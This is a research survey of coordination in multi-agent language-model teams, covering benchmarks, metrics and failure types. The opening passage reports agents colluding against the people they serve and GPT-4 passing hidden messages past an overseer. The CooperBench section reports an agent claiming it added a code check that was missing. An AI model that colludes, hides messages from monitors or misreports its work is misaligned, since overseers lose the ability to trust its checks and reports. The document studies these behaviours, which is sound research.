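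Colluding agents cooperate well, but towards a goal that the people they are supposed to serve do not share. Hammond and colleagues call such agents "jointly misaligned". They cite a study of German petrol stations, where automated pricing raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The pricing programs did not need to exchange messages, since each could respond to the other's prices.

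Better communication can make collusion worse. In another experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to a partner without an equally capable overseer noticing 26% of the time, and less capable models succeeded less often. This is a risk for teams in which one agent checks another, such as Table-Critic. If the judge and the agent it checks come to share a goal, such as quick approval, the judge no longer works as a safeguard. Some researchers think designers can prevent this by restricting the agents' communication channels or by giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues found very few tests of whether such checks withstand collusion.

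## Measuring how well agents coordinate

Researchers usually judge a team by its score, such as the share of tasks it completes. But the score depends on the agents' individual ability and luck as well as their coordination. Suppose the two searchers rescue the casualty in 92% of runs. If the casualty is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, that is far better than the 50% they could manage without communicating. But if the casualty is in a left-hand room nine times out of ten, they could manage 90% without communicating, so 92% is very little evidence that their messages helped.

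Luck can distort comparisons between teams because differences are often small and runs few. In Anand and Pappas's agreement game, honest groups without trimming agreed in six of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. A researcher would need about 3,200 runs of each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 92%. Giving both teams the same tasks and starting situations reduces that number, because neither team then benefits from easier tasks.

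A team can also score well because of skill or computing power rather than coordination. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that many reported gains for language-model teams come from benchmarks designed for single agents, where any system can improve by using more compute. Suppose one agent solves a problem half the time and can recognise a right answer. With four independent attempts it succeeds 94% of the time, so a team of four that scores 90% may have gained nothing from working together.

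One remedy is to score coordination separately. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built a survival game called ALEM, in which some targets require agents to act together or one soon after another. They report rewards from these targets and from ordinary tasks separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. GPT-5.4 did well on one and badly on the other. The coordination score still depends partly on individual skill, since agents that cannot find their way to a target cannot act on it together.

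Tessera and colleagues also checked that the game really requires coordination. They trained agents on several versions and measured how much a teammate's information helped predict an agent's actions. The measure was 0.31 in a version with several agents but no coordination tasks, and 0.61 in the full game. Without such a check, a benchmark may consist of tasks that each agent could do alone.

### Comparisons with other teams and agents

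A team whose members each hold part of the data can be compared with one agent that holds all of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, define the relative coordination cost as

RCC = 1 − (team's success rate) / (single agent's success rate).

If a single, fully informed agent succeeds 95% of the time and the team succeeds 57% of the time, the team's success rate is 40% lower than the agent's (1 − 0.57/0.95 = 0.40).

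The relative gap between a team and a single agent can shrink while the team gets worse, because the single agent also does worse as the data grows. In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues went from 10 agents to 20 and doubled the data. The team's success rate fell from 51.3% to 48.0%, but the single agent's fell further, from 76.7% to 63.3%, so the gap shrank from 33% to 24% of the single agent's rate. Researchers should therefore report both success rates along with the relative gap.

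The cost also depends on how success is defined. Suppose five agents share all their data perfectly, and each then has an independent 95% chance of working out the right answer. If success means that all five submit the right answer, the team succeeds only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. The cost is then 0.19, even though the agents shared their data perfectly.

To find out whether a team is worth using, a researcher needs to compare it with a single agent that has the same tools and the same total computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison across 260 configurations. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent, on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. These are relative changes, so a small absolute gain looks large when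 the starting score is low. For example, going from 5% to 9% is an 80% improvement.

An ablation compares a team that can communicate with one that cannot. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn against creating the second team by removing the channel after training. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so replacing every message with zeros can hurt a team's performance even if the messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training a second team from scratch without a channel.

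The silent team must also be strong, unlike the weak one in CommNet's lever test. An ablation can miss coordination that needs no messages. If both searchers always head for the north door, they coordinate perfectly, and removing their radios changes nothing.

At the other extreme is a planner that sees everything and controls every agent. With both reference points, a researcher can calculate how much of the possible gain a team achieves:

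share of the gap closed = (team − silent team) / (planner − silent team).

If all rooms are equally likely, the baseline is 50%, and the searchers who succeed 92% of the time have closed 84% of the gap between that baseline and perfect success, since (0.92 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.84. If the target is usually in the left-hand rooms, so that the baseline is 90%, they have closed only 20% of the gap.

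This only works if the planner is good. Tessera and colleagues wrote a scripted policy with full access to the game's state, but on the hardest setting it scored lower than the best language model. They call it a reference point, not an upper bound. Even a perfect planner may be an unfair standard, because it can use facts that no agent has yet observed. A fairer limit is the best score the agents could reach if they shared all their observations without penalty, as in Pynadath and Tambe's theorem.

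### Counting messages, tokens and partial answers

Process measures describe how a team worked. Liu and colleagues use three alongside the success rate:

- communication density, D = (messages sent) / (N(N − 1)), where N is the number of agents, so that D = 1 means one message on average from each agent to every other;
- token consumption, C = (tokens that all agents write) / (number of rounds);
- partial correctness, P, the average quality of the agents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

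Five agents that send ten messages have a density of 10/20 = 0.5. When agents communicate through shared files, Liu and colleagues count a message each time one agent reads a file that another wrote.

Low density can be a sign of efficiency. To find the largest number in a list divided among N agents, one agent can collect the largest number from each of the others and send back the answer. This takes 2(N − 1) messages, so the density is 2/N, or 0.4 for five agents and 0.02 for a hundred. Liu and colleagues see falling density in large teams as a sign that agents interact too little, which is plausible for sorting, where any agent may need data from any other, but not for finding a maximum.

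Their token measure can also mislead because it is an average per round. A team that writes 1,000 tokens a round for ten rounds scores better than one that writes 2,000 a round for four, although the first writes 10,000 tokens in total and the second 8,000. The measure leaves out the tokens that agents read, too. When an agent broadcasts 200 tokens to nine teammates, they read 1,800 in total.

A larger team can finish more work while using its members less efficiently. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tracks messages per completed task, how often agents respond, and "pipeline efficiency", which falls when agents do not handle requests and submit finished work in time. When the team grew from 10 to 20 agents, most models completed more tasks in total, but pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

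Another measure is how much faster a team finishes a job than a single agent. If a job takes one agent 60 minutes and a team of five 20 minutes, the speed-up is 3 out of a possible 5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* recommends measuring speed-up along with the share of agents doing relevant work, how redundant their messages are, and how far one bad message spreads.

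Kim and colleagues calculate efficiency by dividing success by overhead. If overhead is the team's work as a multiple of the single agent's, a team that succeeds 80% of the time with four times the work scores 0.2, and so does one that succeeds 30% of the time with 1.5 times the work. A hospital and the operator of a spam filter would choose differently between those two teams, so efficiency cannot replace separate figures for success and overhead.

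The gap between partial correctness and the success rate can show how close a team came. Suppose ten agents must each produce a sorted list, and every list is 90% in order. Partial correctness is 0.9 and the success rate is 0, so the gap is 0.9. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as the loss from agents failing to combine information they already have. But an agent that never received one teammate's data would also produce a nearly correct list. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to check the message log for what each agent had received before it answered. Liu and colleagues did this and found that the most common failure was answering before hearing from enough teammates.

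### Signalling and listening

Messages can look informative without affecting anyone. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving no message.

Speaker consistency measures signalling:

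SC = Σ p(a, m) log (p(a, m) / (p(a)p(m))), summed over every action a and message m,

where p(a, m) is how often the agent sends m and then does a. The result is the mutual information between message and action, or how much the message reduces uncertainty about what the sender will do next. A robot that uses the north and south doors equally often and always announces the right one scores ln 2, about 0.69. A robot that announces a door at random scores 0. But the formula leaves out the receiver, which, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out, may ignore even very informative messages.

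Lowe and colleagues trained two agents on games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and the agents' interests overlapped only in part. Before acting, each agent could send the other a message. In games with four actions per agent, speaker consistency reached 0.51, compared with about 0.01 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves.

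The researchers then repeated the training with changes to the messages or the network.

| Training | Speaker consistency | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.51 | 1.63 |
| Random message delivered in place of every real one | 0.49 | 1.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.12 | 1.58 |

The agents' messages matched their moves just as consistently when nobody could receive the messages, and the differences in reward were within the margin of error. The messages matched the moves because one network produced both. To choose an action, the network had to sort situations by which action was best, so even an untrained message output tended to vary with the action. The receivers could ignore the messages because they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoffs.

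Lowe and colleagues show that signalling can arise without listening. They do not show or claim that this is common, and their agents had little to tell each other. But agents often use the same network for actions and messages, so the same false sign of communication could appear elsewhere.

A simple way to test whether the receiver listens is to use the same formula with the receiver's action in place of the sender's. This measure, called instantaneous coordination, can miss receivers whose response to a message depends on the situation. Suppose two robots should use the same door for heavy crates and different doors for light ones, and half the crates are heavy. When the sender announces "north", its partner goes north with a heavy crate and south with a light one. The partner responds to every message, but over all the crates it is equally likely to use either door whichever message it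 hears, so the measure is 0.

Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC), which keeps the situation fixed and changes the message:

1. Take one situation and find the receiver's probability of choosing each action after each possible message.
2. Weight the messages by how likely the sender is to send them, and calculate the mutual information between message and action in that situation alone.
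3. Repeat this for many situations and average the results.

In the crates example, the message determines the door in every situation, so the causal influence is 0.69. Causal influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of Lowe and colleagues' smallest games and 99.9% of their largest.

Causal influence is the better test of listening, but the simple version measures only a message's effect on the receiver's next action. It would miss the first half of a door code, which the receiver uses only after the second half arrives. Causal influence also doesn't measure whether a message helps the team, so a faulty agent that persuades its team to use the wrong door would score highly.

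Other methods depend on correlation. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a program to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received, and treats better predictions as a sign of stronger listening. But suppose two agents both see a fire alarm, and one reports it while the other leaves. The program can predict the departure from the report, even if the second agent would have left without it.

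Researchers also differ over what listening means. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls Lowe and colleagues' criterion "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter one. *Emergent Language* (2024) uses a looser definition, which counts an agent as listening even if it considers a message, rejects it and does not change its actions. Under that definition, a test of behaviour alone cannot rule out listening.

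### A message about the wrong problem

Vector messages between language models are harder to judge because people cannot read them. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* tested LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model. The researchers changed only the message that reached the receiver, and compared four settings:

- no message;
- the sender's message about the problem at hand;
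- a message of similar length that the same sender produced for another problem in the test set;
- a message that the receiver produced for itself through the same channel, with the same amount of computation.

If U is the receiver's accuracy in each setting, the total gain from the sender's message splits exactly into two parts:

U(this problem) − U(none) = (U(other problem) − U(none)) + (U(this problem) − U(other problem)).

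The first part is the effect of a message that contains nothing specific to the problem. The second, which the paper calls content-attributable gain, is the additional effect of problem-specific content. The table shows both in percentage points, for two versions of the model Qwen3. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and GSM8K contains simpler word problems.

| Test and model | Total change | From a message about another problem | Added by the right content |
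|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 15.00 points when agents communicated, and it still gained 8.33 points when the message was about a different problem. If the only comparison had been with the silent team, the whole gain would have looked like the result of information passed between agents. The paper lists extra computation and reuse of context among the other possible causes of such gains. On GSM8K, the same model's total change was close to zero because the harm from receiving a message roughly cancelled the benefit of its content.

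The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. The smaller model's MATH-500 result comes from one run on 60 problems, so its 15-point gain is a net gain of nine problems. The 95% confidence interval for the part due to content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points for the smaller model and includes zero for the larger one. The results are good evidence that a total gain can mislead, but weak evidence about how much of a typical gain comes from content.

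The fourth setting tests whether a second agent is necessary. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 5.17 points higher with the sender's message about the same problem than with one about another problem, but 2.00 points lower than with a message it wrote itself. The 2.00-point difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that having a separate sender helped. In some runs, a message greatly changed the receiver's prediction of its first word without improving accuracy.

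*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* uses the same kind of swap with models that refine a whole draft over several passes. It replaces the sender's message and keeps the receiver's draft unchanged. Researchers can also swap ordinary text messages, for example by giving a searcher a report from a different building. If the team does just as well, its performance did not depend on the report's content.

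### New partners and worse channels

A team may coordinate well only with familiar partners. The difference between its usual score and its average cross-play score shows how much its members depend on private conventions. In the lever game, this difference was 1.0 − 0.11 = 0.89.

The result of testing an agent with unfamiliar partners depends on which partners the researcher chooses. For example, a Hanabi program trained through self-play did much better with near-copies of itself than with people. A poor cross-play score may also mean that the new partner is bad at the task, so it helps to know how each agent does with copies of itself.

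Tessera and colleagues use that comparison for teams of different language models. They score each model in a team with copies of itself, then subtract the average of those scores from the mixed team's score. If three models score 18, 9 and 6 with their copies, the average is 11, so a mixed team that scores 8 has a difference of −3.

A negative difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models misunderstood one another. If a task needs all three agents to act at once, the weakest may limit the team, and a score near 6 wouldn't be surprising. Roles also matter, since one of Tessera and colleagues' mixed teams did clearly better after its members exchanged roles. A careful test would therefore try every assignment of roles and compare the result with the weakest model's score as well as the average.

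To measure how well a team tolerates an unreliable channel, researchers run the same team at several levels of message loss or delay and report its performance at each level. A single score can hide a sudden collapse, such as the one that stale memory caused in AgentComm-Bench. Losses that come in bursts need to be measured separately.

Total correlation, the measure that Karabag and colleagues use for how much agents' paths depend on one another, gives a guarantee before any test. If each step's communication fails independently with probability q, the team's chance of success is at least

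v − √(1 − e^(−qC)),

where v is its chance with perfect communication and C is the total correlation. For the searchers who toss a coin together to choose a door, v is 1 and C is ln 2. With q = 0.1, the guarantee is 74%. They would really succeed 95% of the time, since they disagree only in half of the one-in-ten cases where communication fails at the toss. The guarantee also requires a model of the agents' behaviour, which is rarely available for language models.

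Total correlation measures only how much a plan depends on communication, so it is useful alongside the success rate. A low value is not in itself a sign of good coordination, since two robots that never move have a total correlation of 0.

### Which test supports which claim

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The team outperforms one agent | A single agent with the same tools and total computing budget |
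| Splitting the information costs little | A single agent with all the data, with both success rates reported |
| Communication helps | A well-trained team without a channel |
| Agents listen to one another | Change the message, keep the situation fixed, and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes |
| The content of messages helps | Replace each message with one about another problem |
| A second agent is needed | Let the receiver write its own message with the same computation |
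| The team is efficient | Count all tokens written and read, and the time taken, at equal success |
| Agents can work with others | Pair them with separately built agents and with people |
| The team can cope with a bad channel | Measure success across several rates and patterns of loss and delay |

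## How teams of language-model agents coordinate in tests

Teams of language-model agents often score lower than a single agent that does the whole job. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found this in maze, data-processing and programming tasks. But teams beat single agents on some kinds of work, and a few large teams have finished substantial programming projects.

### One agent or two

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on mazes on a 6-by-6 grid. Two copies of a model each received a map with a random half of the squares hidden, so the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received both half-maps. The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go when the agents stopped. If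 the shortest route is eight steps and a pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

Almost every model scored lower in a pair than alone. Pairs of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.88, pairs of GPT-4.1 0.55, and pairs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 0.39, although GPT-4.1 mini could also solve mazes alone.

In one failure, an agent described squares as (row, column), and its partner read them as (column, row). Neither noticed the mismatch because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. The first agent then gave up a correct move because its partner reported a wall there, when the wall was on a different square.

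The opening message strongly affected the score. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In its openings, o3 laid out its whole map with labelled coordinates and asked for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead. Davidson and colleagues also tested replacing o3 with a weaker model after its opening message. That single message raised the score substantially, while bringing o3 in later to help two weaker models raised it less. This suggests that many pairs failed because they lacked a convention that one clear message could have supplied.

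The maze is a demanding test of conversation because both agents must approve each move, and many real jobs don't require such constant agreement. The single agents could also review their answers before submitting them, which may account for part of the gap.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each has to add a different feature. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time, but cannot see each other's files. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. People checked that the features were compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions would conflict if merged without coordination.

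Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. Across the five models tested, working in pairs reduced success by about 30% on average. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, because agents could usually do the easy tasks even with a partner, and single agents also failed the hardest ones.

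On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would be expected if each extra agent brought another feature that had to work. If agents fail independently, the two-agent result implies that each succeeds about 83% of the time, so three would succeed together 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with one another. But the tasks came from only three sets, so this is weak evidence about larger teams in general.

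### What messages change

The coding agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but being able to send them did not significantly raise the pairs' success rate. In ALEM, the survival game with joint targets that Tessera and colleagues built, messages made a large difference. The researchers tested 13 models in teams of three, without training them on the game. The table shows how two of the models scored on the hardest setting when the researchers removed one component at a time. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward from coordination targets and from ordinary ones.

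| Component removed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | Gemma 4 31B, coordination | Gemma 4 31B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning (reduced for Gemini, off for Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini lost more than two thirds of its coordination score but relatively little of its ordinary score. Removing a communication channel can give misleading results if agents trained with it, as Lowe and colleagues warned, but these models had not trained on the game. The evidence that messages helped is therefore fairly strong. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (35.7% against 21.7%) and gave a teammate instructions more often (41.1% against 31.1%).

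Agents need to communicate different things in the two benchmarks. In ALEM, they mainly have to settle who acts, where and when. CooperBench agents could settle such matters too, and most models had fewer merge conflicts when they could talk. Pairs that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named more files and line numbers. These are correlations, so abler pairs may simply have planned earlier. Even when two agents edit separate lines of a file, their code may not work together. In one run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged program failed its tests.

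ALEM also shows that a model with strong general skill can coordinate poorly. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ordinary score on the hardest setting, 11.8, but scored only 4.2 on coordination, less than half the score of the far smaller Gemma 4 26B (9.5). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.5, about the same as agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps (17.6). Three of the researchers also played as a team for two hours and scored 18.9 on coordination and 24.4 on ordinary targets. They played only 455 of the 10,000 steps, so their scores would probably have risen with more time. Their results are only a rough benchmark, though, because they come from a single session by people who built the game.

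Part of the models' difficulty was recognising when they needed a partner. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7 on coordination when it received the rules of the original game, and 8.8 when it also received the rules for joint targets and saw cues beside those targets during play.

Teams that mixed different models coordinated worse than teams of copies of one model. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams on ALEM, and all six scored lower on coordination than their members averaged with their own copies, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six scored higher on ordinary targets. One team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner, while the same models averaged 11.9 with their own copies. In the maze study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies. Together they scored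 0.32 or 0.28 depending on which spoke first, a difference within the margin of error. The ALEM result is more consistent but still preliminary, because it covers only six teams.

### Combining what the agents know

*SILO-BENCH* tests groups of agents that must compute with more data than one agent can easily handle. It has 30 tasks, which the researchers ran with teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents. Each agent holds an equal share of the data, and all of them must submit the right answer. Depending on the run, agents communicate by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and they choose for themselves what to share. The researchers ran 1,620 experiments using three open-weight models.

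DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 36.9% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B in 8.2%. The next table gives DeepSeek's success rates by type of task and team size.

| Task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting one result, such as the largest number | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Passing results between neighbours, such as a running total | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
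| Rearranging all the data, such as sorting | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents often found a sensible communication pattern without instructions. To find the largest number, nearly all of them reported to agent 0, which is the most efficient arrangement. For running totals, they mostly wrote to their neighbours and sent some unnecessary messages to others. For sorting, every agent wrote to every other agent, although some sent far more messages than others. A leader sometimes emerged in these harder tasks too, which made the results worse because one agent had to process all the data.

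The researchers conclude that the agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. DeepSeek's scores on the easiest tasks fit this conclusion. They averaged 88.0 for partial correctness but only 62.0 for success, which means many answers were nearly right. In one run, an agent had all the data but submitted 619 when the answer was 620.

Their classification of failures in 301 runs is more mixed. The most common failure, found in 112 runs, was an agent answering before it had heard from enough others. For example, one agent in a team of 100 submitted an answer after contacting only 28 of the others. In 90 runs, agents ended with different answers, and in 86, an agent received everything and still got the answer wrong. A run could have more than one of these failures. About half of the 301 runs succeeded, a much higher rate than in the benchmark as a whole, so the proportions of each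 failure may also differ in the full set.

Part of the loss comes from the amount of data rather than from teamwork. On the hardest type of task, with two agents' worth of data, GPT-OSS-120B solved 80.0% alone and 41.0% as a pair. With a hundred agents' worth, the single agent solved only 10.0% and the team solved none. Since the model mostly failed at that size even when working alone, a team whose members could write and run a sorting program would be a fairer test of whether agents can share large amounts of data.

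### When a team beats one agent

How the work divides matters more than the number of agents in the results of Kim and colleagues. Their equal-budget comparison covered six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joined together without comparing them;
- agents under a manager that assigned work and checked results;
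- agents that debated as equals;
- a hybrid, with a manager and some direct talk between agents.

The table compares the single agent with the best of the four teams on each benchmark, so it slightly overstates how well teams perform.

| Work | One agent | Best team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Manager |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate |
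| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third studies operations, and a manager then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. A team with a manager assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were immediately available, and only the third agent did useful work. Each trial had about 4,800 tokens in total, so a larger team left few for each agent, and messages used up tokens that the agents needed for thinking.

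Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule rests on an interaction in their statistical model, in which extra agents help less when the single agent is already good. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because that interaction was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for similarities among results on the same benchmark. The finding that stayed significant, that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, does not establish the rule. The office tasks also do not fit it, since debating agents improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. How easily a task divides among agents explains the results better than the single agent's success rate does.

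The study estimates that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and managed teams 4.4 times, but it bases these estimates on the tokens spent on extra work, not on the number of wrong answers. Averaged over the six benchmarks, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, while managed teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. Independent teams also had no way to vote or compare answers, which makes them a weak baseline.

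Outside such experiments, teams usually get more computing power than a single agent would. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends several helpers to search the web in parallel. On the company's own test, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. In a related test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance, so the team's gain may owe more to the extra searching than to coordination. The helpers did not talk to one another, and early versions duplicated work when the lead agent's instructions were vague. In one case, when three helpers were assigned to research a shortage of computer chips, one looked into the 2021 crisis in the car industry and the other two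 both investigated supply chains in 2025.

### Sorting the failures

Success rates don't show why a team failed. To study this, Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at Berkeley introduced MAST, a list of failure types, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Human experts read about 150 records of runs and agreed on 14 types, then had a language model label a larger set. The later version of the paper covers more than 1,600 runs of seven systems, including MetaGPT and AutoGen, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 and early 2025.

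| Group | Share of failures | Types, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
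| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The most common failure in the second group is an agent whose actions don't match its reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without it, problems between agents make up about 19% of the failures. The shares also depend on the sample. An earlier version from the same year, with far fewer runs, put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

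Two later papers limit how widely these figures apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the MAST teams shared a workspace and a program that ran the conversation. Repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. These three types account for about a fifth of the MAST failures. Agents that act for different people also have problems that MAST does not cover. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST list of failure types to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it probably matters. Repeated steps, the most common MAST type, appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so they may often be a harmless part of searching for an answer.

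In two independent counts, agents rarely kept information to themselves. Withholding information is the rarest type of failure in MAST, and poor information sharing is among the rarest of 26 labels in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which analysed 3,211 failed runs. This would fit the SILO-BENCH agents that received all the data and still miscalculated. However, the counts may be too low, because a judge reading a log can easily see a repeated step but has to know what an agent should have said to notice an omission. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that different language models, given the same final answers and the same definitions of failure, disagreed about the detailed causes.

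Some failures do not fit any one MAST type. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe three cases in which agents jointly estimated probabilities. In one, mutual criticism led a minority of agents to abandon a correct view, which they count as a breakdown of communication. In another, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier agents had found any real evidence, which is a failure of checking. In the third, the agents settled on a number midway between their views, which no single MAST type describes well.

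### Large teams that hardly talk

Some large teams succeed with very little conversation. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They produced some 100,000 lines of code over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

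The agents had no manager and sent one another no messages. They coordinated through a shared code repository:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file to the repository. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software accepts only the first claim, and the other agent picks something else.
2. The agent works on its own copy of the code.
3. It fetches the others' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and removes its claim.
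4. A new session starts with a fresh context and relies on the notes and code that earlier sessions left.

Each step replaces a message that an agent might have sent. The claim file divides the work, the merge shows each agent what the others have done, and automatic tests show whether the result runs. An agent that breaks a promise to a teammate does little harm here, because the agents don't rely on each other's promises.

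Carlini's 16 agents could work in parallel while hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could take a different test. This stopped working when they had to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random part with the new compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in a different part.

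This success has clear limits. The agents relied on GCC for an early stage of booting the computer, their compiler produced slow programs, and by the end new features often broke old ones. Carlini also put a lot of work into the tests. A C compiler suits this method unusually well because the language has a written standard, large test collections already exist, and GCC can supply the right answer to almost any question.

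Shared files do not guarantee coordination either. In SILO-BENCH, agents running DeepSeek did worst with shared files, succeeding 31.5% of the time against 40.4% with broadcasts. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes similar trouble when Cursor, which makes a programming tool, ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file with locks. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. When Cursor dropped the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. It worked better to have planners divide up the work and workers each finish one task without coordinating with other workers. The agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, although outside programmers who tried the published code reported that it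 did not compile at first.

### Four explanations

*Agents have poor models of their teammates.* Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to an agent that had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32% came from broken commitments. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the merged code lacked the check. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. They suggest that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with users but unhelpful with a partner whose files they can't see.

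That may be true, but the setting could also explain these failures. Human programmers who could not see each other's changes until the end would make similar mistakes. The compiler agents could merge and test at any time, and they worked from the code instead of from beliefs about their teammates. The comparison is loose because the models and projects differed. Rerunning CooperBench with one shared repository would show how much of the loss comes from the isolation.

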